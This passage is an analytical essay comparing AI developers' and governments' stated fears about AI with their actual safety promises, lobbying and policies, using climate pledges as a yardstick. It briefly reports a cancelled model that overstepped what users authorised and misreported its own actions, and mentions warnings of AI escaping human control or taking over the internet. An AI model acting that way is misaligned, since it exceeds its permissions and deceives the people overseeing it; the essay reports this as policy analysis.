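Anthropic's staff were worried well before there were shares to sell. In a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, the reporter Kevin Roose says dread was "a dominant theme" of the conversations when he visited the company in 2023. The staff knew they were talking to a reporter, so his account does not show what they said among themselves.

Some private evidence exists for OpenAI because Elon Musk, who co-founded the organisation and later sued it, placed many of its early emails on the court record. In February 2015, Altman wrote on a public blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May, he told Musk in a private email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. The email shows no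 greater fear than the blog post did, and no clear sign that Altman had invented his fear for the public. He also expected rivals to carry on regardless, which can lead someone who believes AI is dangerous to help build it.

Another email, which OpenAI published in 2024 while defending itself against Musk, does reveal a gap, though a narrower one. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, wrote in January 2016 that the organisation should become less open as it came closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Outsiders who took the name OpenAI as a lasting promise to share its research did not know this. The gap concerned Sutskever's plan for secrecy rather than a hidden belief that AI was dangerous.

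These emails are about a decade old and come from a small non-profit. They are no better a guide to what OpenAI's leaders believe in 2026 than Exxon's 1980 memos are to what its managers believed in 2000.

### Why nobody can score the AI forecasts yet

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes could score Exxon's projections because each one gave temperatures for particular dates. Most predictions insiders have made about AI are less specific. Anthropic's risk report, for example, uses phrases such as "very unlikely", which two readers may take to mean quite different probabilities.

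Even a numerical estimate of extinction is almost impossible to check. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10% and another at 1%. The first is then giving a 90% chance that humanity survives the decade, and the second 99%. If humanity does survive, an observer who began by trusting them equally should lower the chance that the first estimate is the better one only from 50% to 48%. If it doesn't, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts.

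Exxon's scientists disagreed about how much the planet would warm, but their range of estimates excluded zero. AI researchers disagree about whether the danger exists at all, and some put the chance of extinction near zero because they think AI will not develop the way Hubinger fears. Hubinger's estimate is a considered guess about something that has never happened, whereas Exxon's modellers could start from the measured heat-trapping effect of carbon dioxide.

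Shorter-term forecasts may be easier to judge, but the following two concern only what could happen. Neither would be proved wrong if the events it describes had not happened by the end of 2027. Ortutay reports that Amodei warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents (programs that act on their own) and take over the entire internet. Coxon told *The Wall Street Journal* that in the most aggressive scenarios things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

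## Whether AI developers' safety promises match their conduct

Outsiders can often check whether a company kept its promises, whereas nobody can yet check Hubinger's forecast. AI developers have made many safety promises since 2023, and these should be judged by the same questions as climate pledges: how specific the promise was, whether the company kept it, what it gave up to do so, and whether it would have done the same thing anyway.

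### How auditors have graded the promises

In 2023, fifteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looks for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI met 83% of the indicators, Anthropic 80% and Google 77%. The average was 53%, and Apple had the lowest score, at 13%.

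The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights has the model. The average score here was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but the individual scores fit the lower figure.)

These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guards its model weights well but says nothing about it can score poorly. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information. The commitments were also vaguely worded. Two researchers scored every indicator and at first agreed on 76% of the scores, compared with about 50% if they had guessed at the same overall rate.

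Some of the promises, like Russia's emissions target, were easy to keep. Every company reported what its models could do, which also advertises the models. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, many of them because they make no models that produce either. But only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared information about risks with the government.

Companies made more definite promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the law firm Freshfields, each agreed to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counts 20 companies that eventually signed and 12 that have published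 a policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, among the companies that had published nothing. Both still lacked a full framework in mid-2026.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the 12 published policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The study accepts that this is a severe standard for a young industry. But a company that matched the best policy on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies could have avoided much of the shortfall.

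Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" about serious steps like pausing development, and several measured their own risk against that of competitors. Such promises are almost impossible to break, as a Canadian pledge would be if it committed the country to reducing emissions by an appropriate amount, provided that other countries were doing so too.

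In the most recent audit, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. On a scale where 4 is an A, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral, DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI failed. The institute campaigns for slower AI development and some of its experts are well-known critics of the industry, so the grades may be harsh. The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. This finding depends less on the graders' judgment, because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones.

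In September 2026, leaders of Nvidia, Google, Meta, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. It recommends internal controls, a dedicated safety team, outside auditors and an independent board committee. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies already followed several of these practices. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A company could accept these terms just as readily whether or not it feared AI.

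### Two promises that became expensive

In July 2023 OpenAI announced that it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a four-year effort to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

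OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded. If the company had 100 units of computing power in the first year and its supply doubled every year, it would have 1,500 units over four years, and the 20 units it had promised would be 1.3% of the total. Outsiders also could not measure how much the team received, whereas anyone can estimate a country's emissions.

OpenAI may have been sincere when it promised computing power to Leike's team. ChatGPT then brought in customers faster than the company could buy chips, so any chip the team used was unavailable to serve them. The announcement had also helped OpenAI recruit researchers, a benefit it gained whether or not it kept the promise. Its refusals to provide the chips show that it valued the research less than its products. They are weaker evidence of how likely it thought losing control of AI was, since its leaders might have thought the danger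 real but distant, or expected the research to fail.

Anthropic's best-known promise was to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that this commitment appeared in the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. Anthropic kept part of the promise in May 2025, when it added stronger protections to a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. The protections used extra computing power and made the model refuse some harmless questions.

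In February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment to pause. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely consider this a broken commitment, and that some now give no weight to any developer's safety promises.

The episode resembles Canada's exit from the Kyoto Protocol. A promise to pause doesn't constrain a developer until a dangerous model exists, and Anthropic withdrew its promise when its testers were finding it harder to rule out dangerous abilities. Its explanation is what one would expect from a company that believed in the danger and saw no point in stopping alone. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, so it either failed to foresee how they would behave or promised more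 than it was ready to do, as the students in Magdeburg did when they pledged chips they did not contribute.

Anthropic replaced the pause with duties to publish risk reports, submit some of them to outside review and set itself dated goals. It had revised the policy four more times by July, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It has met at least one goal early. In February it promised to build, by January 2027, a method that would find ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It finished in October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. This is useful work, but Anthropic chose the target, judged its own success and had a commercial interest in better safeguards, whereas the old pledge would have required it to give up a product.

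### A cancelled release and a delayed training run

Companies do sometimes give up, or at least postpone, products. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed the decision and gave safety as the reason. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two tests, one of whether it kept to what users had authorised and one of whether it reported honestly what it had done.

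Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was probably a modest sacrifice for OpenAI. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so it still had new products to sell. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If GPT-6.1 would have raised revenue by 5%, and OpenAI lost that increase for one month, the cancellation cost about 0.4% of a year's revenue.

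OpenAI also had a good commercial reason to cancel the launch. Businesses buy these models to work unsupervised in their email, code and accounts. A model that exceeds its instructions and then hides it will lose customers and may bring lawsuits, so an executive who didn't believe AI could cause human extinction might have made the same decision. The cancellation does show that OpenAI's safety staff, or their test results, can stop a launch.

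Anthropic's delay two months later looks more expensive. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next-generation model from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. It was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to work such as alignment and security, after moving dozens in the preceding months, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

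ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that a six-week delay is "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay gives up almost half its lead. If the new model would raise revenue by 50%, delaying that increase by six weeks would cost nearly 6% of a year's revenue, many times the estimate for GPT-6.1. These revenue figures are only illustrative, because neither company has published what it expected to earn from its model.

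Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, which is hard to explain if investors thought the delay would badly damage the business. They may have considered six weeks trivial, or decided that a careful company was less likely to suffer a ruinous accident. But Nolan also describes rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and those could have lifted the shares whatever Amodei had announced about training.

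The timing is also a reason for suspicion. Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading, when it already had the investors' money and was facing protests outside its office. But it could have quieted its critics by doing less. Reassigning more than 100 skilled people, some of them senior, slows the work that customers pay for, and few people outside the company would have noticed if it had moved only 20.

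Anthropic has done less on its own than it wants the law to require. Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days, about a sixth to a quarter as long. A critic could call this hypocrisy, but a company that sincerely believed in the risk while free-riding on others' caution would behave in roughly the same way.

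### What free-riding predicts for three developers

In the earlier model, free-riding explained a tenfold shortfall among ten countries that were certain of the danger. Suppose now that three developers face the same costs and benefits when deciding how far to hold back. Each would hold back by 10 if acting alone, while the joint plan requires 30 from each, so free-riding explains only a threefold shortfall. If a developer does only a hundredth of what the joint plan requires, free-riding cannot be the whole explanation.

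The most likely candidate is leakage. When an AI developer holds back a model, a rival may replace nearly all of it within months.

| How rivals respond to one developer's restraint | Restraint by a developer certain of the danger | Belief an observer infers from the joint plan |
|---|---|---|
| They do not respond | 10 | 33% |
| They fill four fifths of the gap | 2 | 7% |
| They fill the whole gap | 0 | 0% |
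| They copy half of it | 15 | 50% |

Anthropic has experienced something like the second or third row. It had trained its first Claude model by the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly for fear of setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and the race began anyway. Anthropic may have given up the chance to own the most popular product in AI, and it delayed the race by a few months at most. (It was also a small company that might have struggled to serve millions of users.)

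Amodei's theory of how Anthropic does good depends on the last row. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that rivals copy responsible practices once they start losing recruits to a company that has them. Amodei tells new employees to explain to the companies they turned down which practice led them to choose Anthropic. This may well work for practices that are easy to copy. There is less evidence that it works for pausing, since all four companies that had promised to pause under certain conditions have since weakened or withdrawn the promise.

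The model includes each developer's own losses, which in a catastrophe could be everything, including the lives of its staff and owners. Developers therefore have a stronger personal reason for caution than oil executives had. But everyone else would lose far more in total. If each unit of restraint is worth 10 to each of three developers and 970 to the rest of humanity, the best level of restraint is 30 for the developers as a group and 1,000 for the world. The developers could fully believe in the danger, make an agreement that suited them all, and still take risks that the public would not accept.

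Developers might race whether or not they believe AI is dangerous, so it is more useful to study acts on which believers and disbelievers would differ. One is taking a precaution that rivals cannot undo, like Shell's taller platform. A developer that secures its own model's weights protects that model from theft whatever other companies do. Since this also protects trade secrets, even a disbeliever should want it, and a company that warns of catastrophe while leaving its weights poorly guarded has no good excuse. This makes the low scores in Wang and colleagues' study worrying, though secrecy may explain some of them.

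Letting outsiders investigate is more informative than making a promise. Anthropic invited METR's researchers to examine its internal data and interview its staff. The researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, an awkward finding for a company that was asking the industry to slow down. A company that only wanted to look cautious would have had good reason to keep METR out.

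### Lobbying for and against rules

A developer that believes AI is dangerous, and fails to pause only because its rivals won't, should want a law that binds them all. Supporting such a law means giving up much less than pausing alone, and the law would remove the developer's excuse for not pausing. A developer that doesn't believe in the danger would usually oppose the law, unless it hurt competitors more. Lobbying is therefore a better test of a developer's belief than how fast it builds models.

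This test can mislead, because a company can safely support a law it does not expect to pass. ExxonMobil endorsed a carbon tax for years. In 2021 Greenpeace published a secret recording of a senior company lobbyist saying that the tax would never happen and that supporting it gave ExxonMobil something to say. Darren Woods, the chief executive, replied that the remarks did not represent the company's position.

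AI developers faced a more demanding test in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to follow safety plans and exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. It had a real chance of becoming law until the governor vetoed it.

| Developer | Position on SB 1047 | Other political activity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed it, preferring federal rules | Its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that opposes strict state AI laws |
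| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs | Backed a milder California law in 2025; gave $20 million in 2026 to a group favouring AI safety rules |
| Google | Opposed it | Asked the federal government in 2025 to override state rules on the most capable models |
| Meta | Opposed it | Put tens of millions of dollars into groups supporting state candidates friendly to the industry |
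| xAI | Musk supported it | Signed only the safety chapter of the European Union's AI code of practice |

OpenAI has the widest gap between what it has asked for and what it has supported. In May 2023 Sam Altman urged the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. A federal licence would bind every American developer, though not Chinese ones. It therefore avoids a problem with state laws, which a company could oppose while still believing in the danger, because rivals elsewhere might escape them. The Future of Life Institute's experts advised both OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their stated safety commitments.

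Brockman's donations are harder to attribute to OpenAI because the money was his own. The group he gave to, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. An employee who had signed OpenAI's safety promises would still have reason to wonder how firmly Brockman, the company's president, supported them.

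Meta's conduct is closer to its stated beliefs. Its leaders have mostly dismissed the danger, and it lobbies accordingly. In 2024 it reported about $24 million of federal lobbying on all subjects, compared with $1.8 million for OpenAI and $0.7 million for Anthropic. Musk has warned for a decade that AI could cause extinction, and he backed SB 1047 against most of the industry, yet the Future of Life Institute's experts found no evidence that his company xAI had a meaningful safety team. Creating one would have cost Musk more than endorsing the bill did, and he could have done it without a rival's cooperation.

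Anthropic's lobbying matches its warnings better than its rivals' lobbying matches theirs, with some qualifications. The amendments it sought to SB 1047 reduced the state's power to act before harm occurred. The law it backed in 2025 mostly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, which Anthropic already did, so the new burden fell largely on others. Fines under that law are limited to only $1 million per violation, as Stelling and colleagues note. Anthropic's $20 million donation was large by the standards of political groups, but the company raised $81 billion by selling shares later that year.

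Amodei's November proposals would restrict Anthropic more. They include compulsory testing, evaluators inside companies and limits on how quickly developers use one model to build the next, all of which would restrain Anthropic at least as much as slower rivals. In the same essay, Amodei calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable" but promises that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Unlike the 2023 pledge, this promise has no trigger that outsiders could observe, because it depends on what the company believes. It is easier to check whether Anthropic stands by the legislative proposals, because if Congress comes close to passing a 60-day wait, Anthropic's lobbyists will have to support it, seek to shorten it or oppose it.

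## Whether governments' stated concern about AI matches their policies

No company can impose a 60-day wait on its rivals, so Amodei's proposals depend on how seriously governments take the danger. In November 2023 the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Their statements and policies have since diverged.

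### The United States

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI oversight when he returned to office in January 2025, and took more than 16 months to issue a full order of his own. That order, issued in June 2026, asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to examine their most powerful models before release. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) treats this as a sharp change, but *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) notes that the arrangement is voluntary. *美发布新版人工智能行政令* (Wang Daning, 2026), an article in a Chinese military newspaper, reports that an earlier draft gave the government 90 days, some in the industry lobbied for 14, and the White House settled on 30. The order also gave officials 60 days to write a classified test of how well models can attack computer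 systems.

Three months later, on 14 September, Trump posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX". According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he was responding to calls from Amodei, Altman and Musk for more oversight, and likened their warnings to those about climate change, which he also calls a hoax. He asked when the leaders of any industry had requested rules that could bankrupt them. He meant this as a criticism of their business sense, but if the rules would hurt the companies, the request is stronger evidence that the executives believe their own warnings.

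On 29 September Trump signed the voluntary accord with the heads of the main developers and called it "morally binding". The accord left open whether its steps would become law. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that earlier that day he had promised neither to limit AI development nor to support calls for guardrails. On 4 October he created a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The announcement, as quoted in Newsday's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026), gives the task force's purpose as keeping America in the lead and protecting Americans' interests, and mentions no particular danger.

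In early November Trump told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails, as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). Ten days later, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he said that AI was almost completely good but had "some bad elements" that needed to be managed carefully.

Reports differ on one word in his next sentence. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) gives the word as "globalist", as does Kommersant's *Трамп пообещал заблокировать любое «глобалистское регулирование» ИИ* (2026), which cites CBS News. If Trump said "robust", he was rejecting strong rules of any kind,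 including American ones, but if he said "globalist", he may have been rejecting only international rules, which would fit better with what he had just told CBS. The choice of word matters less than it might because, in both English reports, he goes on to oppose anything that would "control and stifle" the technology.

Trump's statements are easier to explain by their audiences than by changes of mind. The dates don't fit changes of mind very well, since he would have to have been worried enough to issue the order in June, lost the worry by September and recovered some of it by November. In September, weeks before midterm elections, he was answering executives whose talk of slowing down had unsettled the stock market. On 29 September he promised one audience that there would be no guardrails, then signed an accord meant to calm public fears, and his beliefs probably did not change between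 the two events.

An *inverse gap* would mean that the administration privately expects more danger than Trump admits. Some of its conduct fits this explanation. It arranged to test models before their release, temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and agreed with China in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. But the June order is mainly about hacking, a danger the administration openly acknowledges, whereas the "hoax" posts are about AI destroying humanity. An official can consistently take hacking seriously and dismiss the idea that AI will destroy humanity.

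A government that didn't fear AI might also want early access to new models, since its spies could use them. Wang Daning notes that the order gives the National Security Agency regular access to new models. The same month, the president told security agencies in a memo to adopt AI faster while protecting frontier models from foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

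Outsiders learned of Exxon's inverse gap because its internal documents became public. The administration's hacking test is classified, and an official who confirmed in August that the testing framework was finished would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Outsiders therefore cannot rule out an inverse gap in the administration's case, but they have little evidence for one. Even a leaked memo might show only what the testers believed, just as the severe warming projected in the 2018 fuel-economy statement was not evidence of Trump's own views.

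The November rule that restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips shows belief in AI's strategic value more than in its danger.

### China

Trump told CBS that China had no restrictions of this kind, but since 2023 China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many generative AI services to the public. These rules are stricter than anything in Trump's order. However, they mostly cover what a chatbot may say, including about politics, so they are better evidence that the Chinese government wants to control information than that it fears losing control of AI.

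In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main theory journal, published an essay on global AI governance. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system.

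*Qiushi* is written mainly for party officials, so the essay was probably not meant only to reassure foreigners. But China also wants a leading role in governing AI, and in 2025 it proposed a new world organisation for that purpose, to be based in Shanghai. Even an official who thought the danger was remote could have found the essay useful in arguing for that role. The essay also doesn't commit the government to anything.

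China's promise to legislate deserves some caution because it has made a similar one before. Its cabinet, the State Council, listed a draft AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025. China's plans for using AI are much more specific. In August 2025 the State Council called for AI agents and smart devices to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The November safety promise has no numerical target or deadline, which suggests that deployment has priority for now, whatever the leadership believes about the danger.

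A new law could change this by requiring developers to test for loss of control and letting regulators stop a release. If it mainly extended existing content rules, the concerns in the *Qiushi* essay that resemble Hubinger's warnings would have had little effect on policy.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union has the most demanding law of the four. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be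 fined up to €1.5 billion, far more than under California's law.

The Union has also retreated. The Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until no later than December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. It argued that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. Industry had lobbied for a delay, and European leaders were worried about falling behind the United States and China.

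The postponement shows that the Commission will give up some protection for the sake of competitiveness. It doesn't prove that Europe's concern was never serious, as critics might claim, because the postponed duties mostly address discrimination and unsafe products. The proposal kept the existing start date for the frontier-model duties, which are the ones that address catastrophe. Fines would be better evidence than either date, because a Commission that believed in the danger would be more willing to fine a powerful American company and face the US government's anger.

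The British government founded the AI Security Institute in 2023, as the AI Safety Institute, to find out what frontier models can do. The institute puts its funding at about £66 million a year, or roughly £1 per resident. In June 2025 the government set aside £2 billion for its plan to expand AI over the following few years. If it spends that evenly over four years, the plan will receive between seven and eight times as much a year as the institute.

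How much a government spends on expanding AI compared with testing it is an imperfect guide to its priorities. Expansion requires supercomputers, whereas testing mostly requires skilled staff, so a government could care equally about both and still spend far more on expansion. A government that thought catastrophe impossible would have little reason to fund an institute to test models, though it might value the influence that comes with expertise.

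Britain's record on legislation is weaker. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. It won the election that July but had not introduced a bill well over a year later. The institute therefore depends on developers' cooperation and cannot stop a release. A law would have cost the Treasury very little, so lack of money doesn't explain the delay. Ministers may have feared driving away investment or annoying the Trump administration, and they could have had either fear while believing the warnings.

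### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, and announced a joint declaration, the Paris Call. Seven weeks earlier, leaders from more than twenty countries had called for stronger human control of advanced AI, but France had not signed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

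Accounts of who signed the Paris Call differ. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the Dutch government's copy, lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and adds a tenth company, Japan's Sakana AI. The Dutch list is probably more reliable because it comes from a signatory. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

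The absences matter more than they would in a climate agreement of similar size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American companies, and the signatories promise to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. The American government has only a voluntary framework for frontier models, so the promise adds little to these companies' obligations at home, and in Europe the AI Act already binds them.

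The table applies the questions used for climate pledges to the declaration's main promises. None of them has a deadline.

| Promise | What an outsider could check | Who would check it |
|---|---|---|
| A common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks | Whether the framework exists | Nobody named |
| Publication of non-sensitive test results in a standard format | What signatories publish, but not what they withhold as sensitive | Anyone |
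| Developers' support for independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Very little, because the wording leaves room to decline | Nobody named |
| Means of shutting down models, including during training and internal use | Very little without access to the company | Nobody named |
| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Whether each government has opened one | Anyone |

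On incident reports, the declaration's signatories only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. According to Stanciuc, the French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak.

The promises in the Paris Call have no deadlines, so it will be hard to show that a signatory has broken them. The Seoul commitments had a deadline, so outsiders could see that Mistral had missed it. Mistral has now signed the Paris Call, and if it has no shutdown mechanism in two years, it can say that it is still working on one.

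A company or government that already tests its models could keep much of the Paris Call without changing anything, as Viet Nam can keep its unconditional climate pledge while its emissions grow. The promise on independent testing refers to "existing practices and arrangements". Signing is therefore weak evidence of concern, though it is still some evidence, since Google and Meta evidently saw some reason not to sign. That reason could have been legal caution or a wish to stay on good terms with the White House.

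The promises about whistleblowers and published results are the most useful, because a government or company that wanted only good publicity would have reason to avoid both. Employees who have a safe way to report problems may reveal what executives would rather hide. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 group of large economies in 2027. If it does, it could propose the dates and the inspector that the Paris text lacks.

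### Why an AI pledge has no equivalent of tonnes

UNEP can measure the gap between a country's climate pledge and its projected emissions in tonnes. Nobody can measure the gap between a government's stated concern about AI and its policies in a similar way, partly because governments have not agreed on what to count.

The most obvious measure for a pledge on AI is the computing power used to train a model, which the AI Act already uses. Developers can measure it and regulators can roughly estimate it. But the same amount of computing produces a more capable model each year as training methods improve, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide traps about as much heat whoever emits it. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability fell each year to a fifth of the previous year's amount, then after three years a limit of 10²⁵ operations would allow a model that would have needed 125 times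 as much at the start, and a country could keep its pledge while the danger grew.

Other measures have different faults. A count of incidents rises when companies report more honestly, so a careful country may look worse than a secretive one. The share of frontier models that independent experts test before release would be easy to calculate, but weak tests would raise it as much as thorough ones.

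The second difficulty is that AI risk has no baseline to measure policies against. Russia chose a flattering baseline for its emissions, 1990, but anyone can look up what it emitted that year. There is no record of how much catastrophic risk from AI a country produced in any year, and no *current-policy path* showing how much it will produce if its laws stay the same. If Britain passes its promised law and no catastrophe follows, observers will not know whether the law prevented one.

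The most serious difficulty is that researchers have no settled estimate of the risk. The value of Britain's spending on the AI Security Institute depends heavily on that estimate. Suppose a year of the institute's work removes one thousandth of the risk that AI kills everyone in Britain, and the government values each of about 69 million lives at £2 million, close to the figure it uses for road safety. Together, those lives are worth £138 trillion.

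| Chance of the catastrophe | Value of removing one thousandth of the risk | Compared with a £66 million budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £13.8 billion | About 209 times as large |
| 1% | £1.4 billion | About 21 times as large |
| 0.01% | £14 million | About a fifth as large |

A critic who accepts Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% will think the budget far too small, while one who puts the chance at one in ten thousand could call it wasteful. The one-in-a-thousand figure is also a guess, so neither critic can show from the budget alone that ministers are insincere.

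The evidence on climate change limits what a well-informed government can reasonably believe, so when such a government does too little, observers have good reason to suspect free-riding or domestic politics. A government that does little about AI may also be free-riding, particularly if it expects its rivals to race ahead, but it may sincerely believe the danger is small. Its inaction is therefore more compatible with disbelief than Canada's missed climate targets are, and observers have less reason to call that disbelief unreasonable.

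Even without a common unit, observers can use part of UNEP's method to look for an implementation gap wherever a government has made a specific promise about AI. For example, Labour promised binding rules, and observers can check whether Parliament has passed them. The ambition gap has no counterpart for AI yet, because governments have never agreed on a limit for AI risk like the one they set for warming in Paris.
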